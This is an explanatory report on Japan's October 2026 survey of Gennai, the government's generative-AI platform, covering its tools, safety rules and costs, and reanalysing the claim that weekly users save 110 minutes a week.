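# Generative AI and the Working Hours of Japanese Government Staff: The Gennai Survey of October 2026

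## What did the Japanese government report in October 2026?

On 30 October 2026, Japan's Digital Agency, which runs shared IT for the government, published its first survey on Gennai (源内), the generative AI platform it built for government staff. The agency estimated that officials who use Gennai at least once a week save an average of about 1.83 hours (110 minutes) a week. Among these weekly users, 54.4% reported saving at least one hour a week, and 71.7% said they were satisfied with the platform.

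The fullest press account is *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足* (2026), from the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞). The agency ran a 22-question online survey from 21 August to 18 September 2026. It received 6,439 responses from staff of the ministries and agencies, the secretariat of the House of Representatives and the administrative office of the Supreme Court. It asked only the 3,078 weekly users among them about satisfaction and time, so all three headline figures describe slightly less than half of the respondents. The average is an estimate, because respondents ticked a range, such as 1 to 3 hours, and the agency counted each answer as the middle of that range.

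Weekly users' satisfaction was fairly mild, with only 16.0% "very" satisfied, 55.7% "somewhat" satisfied, 19.4% neutral and 8.9% dissatisfied. The largest group (35.1%) reported saving 1 to 3 hours a week, but nearly as many (34.6%) reported a change of less than an hour in either direction, and another 10.2% did not know. When asked what had improved, 1,498 weekly users chose being able to produce a first draft quickly instead of starting with a blank page, while 394 had noticed no particular improvement.

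### "Working hours" in the headline

Most English-speaking readers will have learned of the survey from a short wire story by Jiji Press (2026), *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff*. According to its first sentence, government employees have used Gennai to "reduce their working hours" by an average of 110 minutes a week, which is a stronger claim than the one in the survey.

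The agency asked weekly users about the change in their weekly time spent on the work for which they had adopted Gennai. Their answers measure time savings on particular tasks rather than changes in working hours, which are the total time a person works, including overtime. Suppose an official drafts a memo in one hour instead of two, then spends the spare hour checking its figures. The survey would count the hour saved on drafting, but the official's working hours would be unchanged.

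The slip is easy to understand. The Japanese term in the question, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports it, is *gyōmu jikan* (業務時間), roughly "time spent on one's duties", which a translator working quickly could reasonably render as "working hours". The translation also dropped the words that limit the question to work done with Gennai. The agency seems to have been aware of the distinction. It mentioned respondents whose overall time at work had barely changed because they had used the saved time for more thorough analysis or for work they previously could not get to, and who felt that the quality of their work had improved.

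Jiji Press also wrote that over half of "the respondents" had cut their hours by at least one a week. The figure is 54.4% of weekly users, roughly 1,670 people, or about 26% of everyone who responded. Most of the remaining respondents hardly use Gennai or have never registered for it, and the agency did not ask them about time. Nothing in the survey shows that the average Japanese official now works almost two hours less each week, though a reader of the wire story could easily think so.

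### Generative AI and the Digital Agency

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or computer code in response to a request in ordinary language. The systems that handle text use a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict which words come next. Such a model can draft a letter, summarise a long report or explain an unfamiliar regulation. It can also produce false statements in the same fluent prose, so an official who relies on it has to spend time checking its output.

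The Digital Agency opened on 1 September 2021. Its progress report, *活動報告及び今後の取組* (2025), calls it the command centre for Japan's digital society, and it works with other ministries, local governments and private companies. It is partly a supplier of AI. The agency's rollout plan of March 2026, *今後のガバメントAI 源内 の展開*, lists among its tasks providing a common platform for the whole government, pooling what ministries learn and supporting AI models developed in Japan. The agency built Gennai, promotes it to other ministries and, with the October survey, also assesses it. This is common in government, but it is a reason to look closely at how the agency arrived at its figures.

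### Why the government wants its staff to use AI

Nearly every official document cites demographic change as a reason for the government to use AI. Matsumoto (松本, 2025), in *デジタル行財政改革の今後の取組方針について*, a presentation by the minister then in charge of digital reform, put Japan's population aged 15 to 64 at about 74.21 million in 2022 and projected 55.40 million for 2050, a fall of about 25%. A smaller working-age population means fewer civil service recruits and fewer taxpayers, while the share of the population aged 65 and over is projected to rise from about 29% to about 37%. The Digital Agency's slides of August 2026, *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について*, conclude that with fewer officials available, the state needs AI to maintain the quality of its services.

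The government also wants Japanese companies to invest in AI and thinks they are more likely to do so if ministries go first. Officials who use AI every day should understand it better when they regulate or support an industry that is adopting it. The documents sum up this approach with a proverb from the Chinese classics, "begin with Kai" (隗より始めよ), which means roughly that whoever proposes something should do it first. The agency's paper for the launch of the large-scale trial, *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), opens with a plainer version, "government first", and promises that senior officials in Kasumigaseki, Tokyo's ministry district, will lead by example.

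The August slides list four aims for Gennai: to improve the quality and efficiency of officials' work so that they can shift to more creative and strategic tasks, to help them spread AI in the fields they oversee, to show the public what trustworthy AI is good for, and to encourage the domestic AI industry. None of these is a shorter working week, although the background reasons include reform of officials' working practices, a phrase that in Japan usually includes cutting overtime. A draft government reform paper of July 2026, *デジタル行財政改革 取りまとめ２０２６（案）*, connects the time and resources that digital technology frees with investment in growth areas. On that view, officials who use saved time for other work are doing what the policy intends.

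According to a Digital Agency briefing of January 2026, *ガバメントAIの取組について*, the cabinet adopted a digital policy plan in June 2025 that included building a "Government AI", and an economic package of 21 November 2025 made the state's own use of AI the starting point for spreading it through society. On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi gave the government's AI headquarters seven instructions. The first was to make full use of Gennai and make it available to more than 100,000 government staff from May 2026, but it set no target for working hours. Takaichi asked officials to use Gennai to work creatively and to show the public the value of AI they can trust.

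On 23 December 2025, the cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan, the national strategy required by Japan's AI law of May 2025. The September 2026 edition of the agency's slides, *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について*, reproduces the passage on government use of AI. It says that everyday use of AI should improve the quality of officials' work, and that in the long term all central government staff, including those in regional offices, should be able to notice the improvement. It also calls for a scheme to get managers using AI early. The cabinet revised the plan on 14 July 2026. The new text describes the rollout of Gennai, mainly to staff at ministry headquarters, as already done, and adds that the government should not depend too heavily on any one supplier or underlying model.

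On 20 October 2026, ten days before the survey results came out, the cabinet set up a council of ministers to drive AI and digital reform across government, as Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reports in *政府、AI・デジタル改革推進会議を設置*. The chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI and digital reform co-chair the council, which replaces a digital reform council from 2023.

### From one agency to about 180,000 staff

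Gennai started as an internal project built by the Digital Agency's own developers, and all of the agency's staff could use it from May 2025. *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (Digital Agency, 2025) reports that about 950 of roughly 1,200 employees used it in the first three months, more than 65,000 times in total, or about 70 times per user. A take-up of about 80% is high, but these employees worked at the agency responsible for promoting AI, alongside the colleagues who had built the tool, so it would be unwise to expect the same from a regional labour office.

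Several hundred staff at some other ministries began trial use of Gennai in January 2026, according to *Japan to launch major trial of Genai AI platform* (2026) on AiSeek, a site of machine-written news summaries. Many officials already had another form of generative AI. A Digital Agency summary of ministries' reports, *令和７年度第３回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026), shows that by the end of December 2025 all 25 ministries and agencies had started using at least one generative AI system, and 18 had made one available throughout the organisation. This complicates any before-and-after comparison, because the agency's question about time does not separate officials who had another AI tool from those who had none.

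The large-scale trial began on 28 May 2026 and runs until March 2027. The agency plans to reach about 180,000 staff across all ministries and agencies, but that figure doesn't show how many use the platform. On 29 May about 100,000 staff had access, according to another AiSeek summary, *Government AI 'Gennai' launches large-scale pilot for about 180,000 officials* (2026). That was close to what Takaichi had asked for. The rest were to follow in stages. The survey opened twelve weeks after the trial began, so many respondents had probably used Gennai for three or four months at most, and some for less. Savings could grow as people learn what the tool is good for, or shrink once the novelty wears off.

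Full use of Gennai should begin in fiscal 2027, which in Japan starts in April. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) says in *公共機関における状況*, a section of its 2026 white paper, that this step will take the results of the trial into account. AiSeek adds that ministries using Gennai will then be expected to budget for it. The survey is therefore an early part of the evidence ministries will have when they start paying for Gennai.

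### How the agency read the result

At a press conference on the day of publication, Digital Minister Furukawa said that 54.4% of weekly users save at least an hour. The agency's announcement has the same figure, but a heading in its summary slides has 54.5%, probably because of rounding.

According to AiSeek's summary of the announcement, *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026), the agency took the 71.7% satisfaction rate as confirmation that AI is effective in government work. This seems too strong. The agency asked only people who use Gennai every week, which would exclude officials who tried it, found it useless and stopped. The figure shows that most regular users like the tool well enough, but not how much it helps a typical official.

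The agency was more careful about the purpose of the savings. It described AI as a way to ease the load on staff and let them concentrate on more important work, with better public services as the eventual goal. One respondent wrote that staff were now completing guidelines themselves in about three months, when the office used to contract them out and wait six months to a year each time. If this is accurate, it is a substantial gain that a question about minutes saved per week would largely miss.

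The agency also acknowledged that 31.2% of all respondents had registered for Gennai but used it rarely or never. It thinks some of them have no particular reason for not using it and just never had an occasion to start, and it plans to encourage them. It worries that a gap in output and productivity could open between staff who use AI and staff who do not. Some respondents feared that the work of colleagues who cannot or will not use AI would fall to those who can. Nihon Jiji Shimbun lists three plans the agency has for responding to the survey: better tools for keen users, more effort to make use habitual, and ways of working that are not dictated by AI. It places the respondents' fear under the third.

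The agency began offering one of those tools, AI agents, on Gennai on 20 October, before the results appeared. Agents carry out several steps towards a goal using files and tools, instead of only answering a prompt. The survey reported in October had closed a month before the agents were introduced, so its figure of 110 minutes reflects use of the platform without them. The agency plans a second survey for around January 2027 to see what the agents have changed, and will then compile its findings on the whole trial.

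## What is Gennai, and what do officials do with it?

Gennai runs in a web browser. Its name is a pun on "gen AI" and on Hiraga Gennai, an eighteenth-century inventor. Officials can use a general chat tool, much like a commercial chatbot, or choose from a menu of smaller applications that each handle one kind of task. The Digital Agency's own developers build most of these applications. The menu has grown quickly, from 25 applications in service on 20 February 2026 in the agency's list to 31 on 29 May in the launch paper and more than 40 in the September slides.

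These are some of the applications on the February list:

| Application | What it does |
|---|---|
| Chat | Drafts, summarises, translates and rewords text, and helps officials work through ideas |
| Legal research (nicknamed Lawsy) | Writes a detailed report in answer to a question about laws and regulations |
| Official document proofreading | Checks a text against the government's guidelines on official writing |
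| Subsidy search | Searches jGrants, a government database of subsidies, and sets out who can apply, for how much and by when |
| Japanese–English translation | Translates with PLaMo, a Japanese system, without sending the text outside the government's cloud |
| Help with internal systems | Answers questions about the systems for travel expenses, supplies and electronic approvals |
| Past parliamentary answers | Searches the records of the Diet, Japan's parliament, for what the government has already said on a topic |
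| Meeting records | Turns conversation data from Microsoft Teams into minutes |

Some of the tools deal with problems specific to Japanese offices. One takes spreadsheets laid out to look like printed forms, which officials jokingly call "god Excel", and converts them into plain tables that software can analyse. By May the agency had added a tool that traces the history of a policy through parliamentary answers, amendments and advisory reports, and attaches sources and a confidence level to its findings.

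Officials may not use the specialised tools much. *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026), a set of agency slides from February, gives figures for the Digital Agency's own staff from May to July 2025. In that period, 717 people tried the chat tool at least once, compared with 378 for document drafting, 324 for summarising and 305 for proofreading. The ten most popular applications all appear to be general ones, and they don't include legal research or the search of parliamentary answers. Staff at a ministry that drafts a lot of legislation might choose differently. Still, much of what people did with Gennai in those months seems to have been work an ordinary chatbot could also do.

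### The models behind it

In February 2026 officials could choose between four language models in the chat tool: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from the American company Anthropic, and Nova Lite from Amazon Web Services. The September slides leave out Sonnet 4.5. A footnote dates this list to March, but the launch paper still included all four models at the end of May, so the agency probably updated the list without changing the date. The agency planned to add and replace models, so officials may have newer ones by now.

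All of these models come from American companies, which is awkward for a government that does not want to depend too heavily on any one supplier. The agency therefore invited Japanese developers to apply between December 2025 and January 2026, and in May it signed contracts with five companies:

- NTT Data (tsuzumi 2)
- SoftBank (Sarashina3 mini)
- NEC (cotomi v3)
- Fujitsu (Takane 32B)
- Preferred Networks (PLaMo 2.0 Prime)

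For now, only officials at some ministries are to test how well these models suit government work. Under the terms in the January briefing, the companies must provide their models free during fiscal 2026, supply benchmark results against the leading foreign models, and let the agency publish part of its evaluation. The companies have an incentive to accept because the agency plans to buy Japanese models for Gennai from fiscal 2027. It intended to open applications in November 2026 and choose models after running its own tests.

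In the September slides, the agency commits to choosing models on performance, whether Japanese or foreign, and also to promoting Japanese ones. These aims will conflict if the Japanese models perform clearly worse.

### What officials may type into it

Gennai's main advantage over a public chatbot is that officials can use it with non-public material. It runs on Government Cloud, the government's shared cloud platform, using services that have passed a state security assessment. According to the September slides, all processing and storage take place in Japan, and the contracts bar suppliers from using officials' questions or the answers to train or improve their models.

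Gennai accepts information up to class 2 of the Japanese government's three confidentiality classes. Class 1 covers material that could be made public, and class 3 covers secret documents. Class 2 covers information that the government does not treat as secret but would probably withhold if someone filed a disclosure request, such as many unpublished policy drafts. Each ministry sets its own rules within the class 2 limit, so an official in one ministry may be allowed to paste in a draft that an official in another may not.

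According to the agency's summary, ministries reported no incidents involving any of their generative AI systems up to the end of December 2025. That is mildly reassuring, but the ministries were reporting on themselves, and the large-scale trial of Gennai had not yet begun.

### A legal question, from request to checked answer

Suppose an official needs to know which employers must file a plan to help staff combine work and childcare. A language model using only its training data might give a threshold that the Diet has since changed, or cite an article of the law that does not exist.

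Many AI tools reduce this risk by looking things up first, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Developers split a collection of documents into short passages and index them, often by converting each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the software converts it the same way and finds the closest matches. It then gives the model the question and those passages, with an instruction to base the answer on them. The model does not change, so when a rule changes, staff only need to replace the document.

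Gennai's help tools for the travel, supplies and approval systems work this way, using manuals and lists of common questions. The September slides give less detail about Lawsy, but they describe the same approach, in which it consults statutes and shows the basis for its answers. The official types in the question about employers, and Lawsy returns a report that points to the relevant provisions.

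The official then has to check the report. The agency's rules for Gennai, issued in October, require staff to confirm important information in a primary source, such as the text of the law, and to verify any calculation by another method. Here, the official must open the cited articles and check that they are current and support the report's claims before copying anything into a memo.

Checking the citations will not catch every mistake, because the search can miss a relevant exception and leave the conclusion wrong even when everything the report cites is accurate. A newcomer may not notice a gap that an official who knows this area of law might spot in a minute, so the time the tool saves depends a good deal on who is using it.

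The agency is also building a shared library for such searches. It is buying the May 1947 to February 2027 issues of the official gazette, where the government publishes laws and notices, and collecting other material such as white papers and Diet records. It estimates the collection at more than 18 million pages. Ministries can add their own manuals and legal commentaries, which may be more useful for everyday work because a general chatbot is unlikely to have been trained on them.

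### The benefits that users named

The October survey asked the 3,078 weekly users how their work had improved and allowed more than one answer. Nihon Jiji Shimbun gives the counts for the most common replies:

| Answer | Weekly users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quicker first drafts, with less need to start from nothing | 1,498 | 49% |
| Quicker learning in unfamiliar fields | 1,088 | 35% |
| Finding what they need in large volumes of documents | 1,059 | 34% |
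| No particular improvement | 394 | 13% |

The third answer is about documents that people previously could not get through. An official who can now draw on a 400-page report they would otherwise not have read does better work but saves no time, and may take slightly longer.

The survey's other results suggest that this is common. About 1,065 weekly users said the time they spent on the work had changed by less than an hour a week in either direction, but only 394 had noticed no particular improvement, so several hundred people probably found Gennai useful without saving an hour a week.

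One respondent's office now completes guidelines in about three months, when contractors took up to a year, but AI is probably only part of the reason. An office that does the work itself doesn't have to run a tender or brief a contractor. The figures also measure how long the job takes from start to finish, not the hours officials spend on it, which may well have gone up because staff now do the contractor's work. The public gets its guidelines sooner and the ministry saves the contractor's fee, but the difference shouldn't be counted as nine months of officials' time saved. Another respondent did report working fewer hours, and said this had made it possible to work while raising children without sacrificing family life.

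The agency has promoted some larger savings. In 2025 the agriculture ministry surveyed rice farmers about their production plans and received 8,095 responses. The Digital Agency used AI to test more than 20 of the ministry's hypotheses against the answers. According to the February slides, this cut about two months of work for one official to about three days. The agency made this estimate itself and did the analysis for the ministry, so the comparison does not show what a typical official could do alone with Gennai.

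AI may help most with tasks such as sorting public comments. Ministries must read the comments people send in on proposed policies, and organised campaigns can produce tens of thousands of them. The agency used AI to sort 38,000 comments for the land ministry, as part of a service that returns results in about a week. It has since added a sorting tool to Gennai. Few officials will face that many comments, so such a tool can save one office a great deal of work but hardly affect the average across all officials.

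### AI agents, from 20 October

The agency found that its ready-made applications worked well for drafting, summarising and translating, but less well for jobs that involve many files, web searches and a ministry's own decision criteria. It therefore added AI agents.

Akinai (2026), in *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表*, describes a new AI agent environment with three parts, including Agent Chat and Gennai Kobo (源内工房, "Gennai workshop"). Agent Chat, which the agency began rolling out to ministries on 20 October, takes instructions in ordinary language, works through several tasks and delivers the result as a file. Gennai Kobo, which the agency aimed to introduce by about December 2026, gives an official a private space where an agent can browse websites, run commands and build working software, in chains of up to several hundred steps. Akinai compares the two with Claude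 Cowork and Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agents for office work and programming.

The third part, Gennai Library, will let ministries share "skills", which are written procedures that an agent can follow. Each includes the steps, the criteria for judgement, the reference documents and the exceptions. Much of this knowledge now exists only in the heads of experienced staff, and Japanese officials change posts often. If someone who has handled disclosure requests for years writes down the procedure, a successor could run it on their first day. This could be worth more than faster drafting, but it depends on busy people taking the time to write good skills and keep them up to date.

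Building an agent may also take more help than the agency's description of the tools implies. Thirty-four officials from 27 organisations signed up for a first workshop on 17 November to build prototype agents for problems from their own work. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作 デジタル庁が初のワークショップ、27組織34人参加* (2026) reports that about 20 technical advisers from 11 AI companies were to assist them, more than one adviser for every two officials.

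The October survey covers only the chat tool and the ready-made applications. Agents could raise its estimate of time saved considerably, because they take over whole sequences of work. They could also require more checking, because they produce more output and an error in an early step can carry through to all later steps.

### The safety rules

On the same day as the agents, the agency published the Gennai standard (源内基準), a set of rules it wrote with help from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The standard sets out separate duties for the officials who use Gennai, the people who manage it in each ministry and the agency's developers. Ministries must also follow the government-wide guideline on buying and using generative AI, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026).

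The first of the 11 principles for users is to use AI actively and not avoid it excessively. Most of the rest are about caution. Akinai reports that officials must not copy AI output into official documents unless a member of staff has checked it, and that they remain responsible for the final decision. They must not use outside AI services that their organisation has not approved. They may search for information about a person only when their duties require it, and must not use AI to infer the person's unstated beliefs or predict their behaviour. If a use looks high-risk, they must report its purpose, risks and planned safeguards to their ministry's chief AI officer.

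Under the rules for agents, users of Agent Chat should back up important files, limit what the agent can access and check the files afterwards, because a badly worded instruction could lead the agent to delete or overwrite them. To start, they only have to accept a pop-up notice. Kobo is riskier because an agent with direct access to the web could leak information. The agency will admit only staff who have shown a certain level of knowledge, for example in a test, and have been confirmed by a manager.

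Kobo's users must not run any process they do not understand, and must stop and report anything abnormal. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with the September slides, which promote Kobo as needing no specialist knowledge. An official who cannot read code can check whether a program gives the right answer on a few examples, but will struggle to understand what it does over several hundred steps. Taken literally, the rule would exclude many of the people the agency is building the tool for. In practice, officials will probably interpret it loosely, and managers' decisions about whom to admit will matter more than the rule's wording.

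### What Gennai costs, and who pays

The money for the trial comes from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, which gave the Digital Agency 4.4 billion yen for its Government AI programme. That is about 24,000 yen for each of the 180,000 staff in the trial, but this is only a rough guide to the price of Gennai because the money also covers much else. According to the launch paper, KDDI, a telecoms company, runs the help desk and encourages staff to use the platform, and NTT Data develops the underlying system. Other contracts cover data collection, consulting, promotional videos, trial applications for the labour ministry and a tool for drafting parliamentary answers. Later years are likely to cost more, because the Japanese models are free to use this year.

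Ministries will pay for Gennai themselves from fiscal 2027. According to the January briefing, they were expected to request the money in the spring and summer of 2026. On that timetable, they had to decide before the agency had any survey results to show them. Neither the launch paper nor the September slides gives a total for fiscal 2027 or a price per user. A ministry can also run its own copy on its own responsibility, because the agency released part of Gennai's code in April 2026 for anyone to use free. The agency plans to add the agent tools in about February 2027.

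The bill will depend on how people use the platform. Suppliers charge for models by the token, a unit of text of roughly a word or less, counting both what the official enters and what the model produces. Under the Gennai standard, staff should therefore keep their instructions short, avoid pasting in documents they do not need and choose a model no more powerful than the task requires. Agents will make the bill harder to control, since a single request can set off hundreds of steps that each use tokens. The number of daily users may also grow, to as many as about 280,000 staff once Gennai is in full operation, according to the February slides.

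The Fiscal System Council, which advises the finance minister, published its proposals for next year's budget on 20 November 2026. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府のシステム経費、4年で4割増の1兆300億円 財政審「源内」の重複投資も指摘* (2026), the council noted that government spending on information systems had risen from about 720 billion yen in fiscal 2020 to about 1.03 trillion in fiscal 2024, and raised the problem of duplicate investment in connection with Gennai. Most ministries already had their own generative AI systems before the trial began, so some overlap would not be surprising. The council wants a rule requiring ministries to set out the costs and expected benefits of their systems over several years before they spend the money.

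## How was the figure of 110 minutes a week calculated?

The Digital Agency's question about time spent on work done with Gennai had eight possible answers, most of them ranges of hours. The agency assigned each answer a value in hours and averaged these values over all 3,078 weekly users. Nihon Jiji Shimbun gives the full distribution and nearly all the values. The last column below is each answer's share multiplied by its value.

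| Answer | Share of weekly users | Counted as | Adds to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 hours less | 35.1% | 2 hours saved | 42.1 minutes |
| 3 to 5 hours less | 10.9% | 4 hours saved | 26.2 minutes |
| 5 to 10 hours less | 5.2% | 7.5 hours saved | 23.4 minutes |
| 10 hours less or more | 3.2% | 10 hours saved | 19.2 minutes |
| About the same (within one hour) | 34.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Don't know | 10.2% | 0 | 0 |
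| 1 to 3 hours more | 0.6% | 2 hours lost | −0.7 minutes |
| 3 hours more or above | 0.1% | 3 hours lost | −0.2 minutes |

In hours, the sum is:

0.351 × 2 + 0.109 × 4 + 0.052 × 7.5 + 0.032 × 10 − 0.006 × 2 − 0.001 × 3 = 1.833

That is 110 minutes, which matches the published average. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's account omits only the value used for 5 to 10 hours. It must be 7.5, the middle of the range, because 7 would give an average of 1.81 hours and 8 would give 1.86.

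The 110 minutes is a mean, the total saving divided by the number of people, but readers of a translation could mistake it for a median. The Japanese account calls the middle of each range the *chūōchi* (中央値), which in statistics usually means the median, the value for the person in the middle of a group. The median saving is lower, for reasons explained below.

Asking for ranges is reasonable, because most officials could more easily say that they saved between one and three hours last week than that they saved 95 minutes. But the agency then had to choose a number of minutes to represent each range, and other choices would have given different averages.

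### How much the agency's choices matter

The biggest unknown is where people fall within the ranges. If everyone who ticked 1 to 3 hours saved one hour, everyone who ticked 3 to 5 saved three, and so on, the average would be about 1.2 hours. If everyone was at the top of their range, it would be about 2.4 hours. Both figures count "about the same" as zero and the two open-ended answers as 10 and 3 hours, as the agency did.

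Neither extreme is realistic, but the true figure is probably somewhat below the middle. Among weekly users, 35.1% reported saving between 1 and 3 hours, 10.9% between 3 and 5, and only 5.2% between 5 and 10. Because the numbers fall so quickly from one range to the next, they probably also fall within each range, with more people saving an hour and a half than two and a half. If the average within each range was a quarter of the way up instead of halfway, the estimate would drop to about 92 minutes.

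Counting "about the same" as zero probably makes the overall figure too low. The answer covers everything from almost an hour lost to almost an hour saved, so zero is the right average only if the small gains and losses cancel out. Far more people reported larger savings than larger losses (54.4% against 0.7%), so small savings are probably more common than small losses too. If the people who answered "about the same" saved an average of 15 minutes each, the overall figure would rise by about five minutes.

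The counted saving also jumps at one hour. An official who saves 55 minutes counts as saving nothing, while one who saves 65 minutes counts as saving two hours. If one weekly user in twenty rounded a saving of 50-odd minutes up to an hour and ticked the higher range, the average would rise by six minutes. When the agency repeats the survey in January 2027, a rise of a few minutes could therefore come from a small change in how people round.

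It is harder to decide how to count the 10.2% who answered "don't know". The agency counted them as saving zero hours. Leaving them out raises the average to about 2.0 hours, but this assumes that they saved as much as those who gave an answer, and someone who saved five hours a week would presumably have noticed. Zero may be slightly too low for this group, but it is the more cautious choice and probably the better one.

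The agency also cautiously counted everyone who ticked "10 hours or more" as saving 10 hours, the least they can have meant. If they saved 15 hours on average, the overall figure would be about 120 minutes. But these answers are also the ones that most need checking, because 10 hours is more than a quarter of a standard working week, and some respondents may have been thinking of a single large job rather than a normal week. Without these answers, the average is about 94 minutes.

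| Change to the calculation | Average per weekly user |
|---|---|
| None (the agency's method) | 110 minutes |
| Every closed range at the end least favourable to Gennai | 74 minutes |
| Every closed range at the end most favourable to Gennai | 146 minutes |
| Savings a quarter of the way up each closed range | 92 minutes |
| "About the same" counted as 15 minutes saved | 115 minutes |
| "Don't know" left out | 122 minutes |
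| "10 hours or more" counted as 15 hours | 120 minutes |
| "10 hours or more" left out | 94 minutes |

Using a lower point within each range and counting a small saving for "about the same" are the two changes that the distribution best supports. Together they give a little under 100 minutes, so the agency's estimate may be slightly high. But its choices were not slanted to produce a big number, and two of them lowered it. A fair summary of what weekly users reported would be "between an hour and a half and two hours". Answers given in ranges are not precise enough to justify the second decimal place in 1.83 hours. All these figures rely on self-reports, and people may misjudge their own savings.

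### Why the typical user saves less than the average

The 8.4% of weekly users who reported saving five hours or more, about 260 people, account for about 39% of the total saving. The roughly 100 of them who ticked "10 hours or more" account for over a sixth of the total. The agency counted 45.5% of weekly users as saving nothing or losing time.

If the 3,078 weekly users are ranked from most time lost to most time saved, those counted as zero or below make up the first 45.5%, so the median falls just inside the range of 1 to 3 hours. It is about an hour and a quarter a week if the answers in that range are evenly spread. Leaving out the people who did not know raises it to about an hour and a half. With the agency's own values, the median is two hours in both cases, because everyone in that range is counted as saving two hours.

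The difference matters to anyone who plans work around the average. Based on the survey, a manager with ten weekly users could expect four or five to have no measurable saving, three or four to save 1 to 3 hours, one to save 3 to 5 hours and perhaps one to save more. Ten times 110 minutes is a little over 18 hours a week, but the office will reach that total only if it has someone near the top of the range. Many offices will have no such person, and a few will have two.

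The 110 minutes also looks large given how often people use the platform. More than half of the weekly users (1,698) use Gennai only once or twice a week. Someone who uses it twice a week would have to save almost an hour each time to reach 110 minutes. That is believable for drafting a long document or summarizing a thick report, but not for rewording an email. Nihon Jiji Shimbun gives one distribution for all weekly users, so it is unclear whether the large savings come mostly from the 669 people who use Gennai almost every day. If they do, the average for people who use it once or twice a week must be well below 110 minutes.

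### The average over all respondents

The 3,078 weekly users reported saving a total of about 5,640 hours a week. Averaged over all 6,439 respondents rather than just the weekly users, that is about 53 minutes per person.

This calculation assumes that the other 3,361 respondents saved no time with Gennai, since the agency did not ask them. The assumption is safe for 1,674 of them, because they had never registered or had never used the platform after registering. The remaining 1,687 hardly use it but may occasionally save a little time. If they saved an average of 15 minutes a week, the figure for all respondents would rise by only about four minutes. Some of the 3,361 may save time with other AI tools, but that would not be a saving from Gennai.

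Japan's law on the working hours of national civil servants sets the standard week at 38 hours and 45 minutes, not counting breaks. Measured against that:

| Group | Average saving | Per working day | Share of the standard week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 110 minutes | 22 minutes | 4.7% |
| All respondents, if the rest saved nothing | 53 minutes | 11 minutes | 2.3% |

For officials who work a lot of overtime, the shares are smaller. In a 50-hour week, 110 minutes is about 3.7%.

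Both averages are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The 110 minutes is the better guide to what Gennai does for people who use it regularly. A ministry deciding whether to pay for access for its whole staff needs a figure closer to the 53 minutes, because some employees will never open the platform. A saving of 2.3% would still be worth having if it were real and cheap, but it is much smaller than the headline suggests.

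The Jiji Press wire story mixed up the two groups, which affects every share it gave. It implied that 35.1% of all respondents saved 1 to 3 hours, but the correct share is 16.8%. With the same correction, the share who saved 3 to 5 hours falls from 10.9% to 5.2%, the share who saved 5 to 10 hours from 5.2% to 2.5%, and the share who saved 10 hours or more from 3.2% to 1.5%. The share whose time stayed about the same falls from 34.6% to 16.5%. Jiji Press also left out the people who did not know and the few whose work took longer, so its percentages add up to only 89%.

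### Why not multiply by 180,000?

Multiplying 110 minutes by the roughly 180,000 staff covered by the large-scale trial would give 330,000 hours a week, the standard working time of about 8,500 full-time officials. Some official wording encourages this extrapolation. The AI Basic Plan as revised in July 2026, which the August slides reproduce, describes AI use by as many as 180,000 government staff as already in progress.

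But 180,000 is the number of people the agency plans to reach, not the number who use Gennai. Even among those who responded to the October survey, 21% had not registered.

Multiplying by 53 minutes instead would account for people who do not use the platform and give about 158,000 hours. This estimate is still unsound because it assumes that the respondents are typical of all 180,000 staff.

The average may be skewed because staff chose whether to answer. An official who uses Gennai every day has more reason to fill in a 22-question form about it than one who rarely thinks about it. That would make weekly users too common among the respondents, and enthusiastic users too common among the weekly users. Annoyed users may also have been keen to respond, so the direction of the error isn't certain, but an overestimate seems more likely. Nihon Jiji Shimbun also cautions that the published material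 does not show how well the respondents represent the whole group. The small share of staff who responded, about 3.6% of 180,000, is not a problem in itself. If the agency had picked people at random and nearly all of them had answered, a survey of this size would normally place the average for weekly users within about five minutes of the true one, apart from the uncertainty about the ranges.

The only saving the survey records directly is the 5,640 hours a week reported by the weekly users who answered. Spread over 180,000 people, that is less than two minutes each. The 5,640 hours is surely too low as an estimate for the whole government, because many Gennai users did not take part. The multiplied figure of 330,000 hours is almost 60 times as large, and the survey alone cannot show where the real total lies between the two.

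A better estimate would start from the actual number of weekly users across the government. The agency should be able to count them, since the September slides describe a dashboard that tracks the use of Gennai across organisations. It plans to release the dashboard's design and software but keep the government's own usage logs private. If there were 40,000 weekly users, for example, an average of 110 minutes would imply about 73,000 hours a week. The agency could improve on this by comparing respondents with other users in the logs and giving more weight to the answers of groups that rarely responded. The total would still depend on people's own estimates of the time they saved.

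## Who uses Gennai, who does not, and why?

Of the 6,439 people who answered the October survey, 48% use Gennai at least once a week and 52% rarely or never do. These shares may be very different across the government as a whole, because staff chose whether to answer.

### Who answered

The Digital Agency conducted the survey using Microsoft Forms. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2,467 respondents (38%) worked in ministry headquarters and 3,972 (62%) in regional offices. Most held junior or middle ranks, with unit chiefs making up 30.4% of respondents, assistant directors 27.5% and ordinary staff 19.8%. Another 8.1% were division directors, 2.5% were office directors, and 0.5%, about 32 people, were deputy directors-general or above. The newspaper's breakdown omits the remaining 11%.

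The newspaper does not report how many people the agency invited or the response rate. If the agency invited only the roughly 100,000 staff who had access at the end of May, about 6% replied. If it invited all 180,000 in the large-scale trial, fewer than 4% did.

Enthusiasts were probably more likely than others to answer the survey, which would raise the usage figures. But the busiest officials may have the most to gain from AI and the least time for a questionnaire, which could lower them. The large share of regional staff among respondents could also lower the figures, because the government rolled Gennai out mainly to headquarters first and some regional respondents had probably had little time to form a habit of using it.

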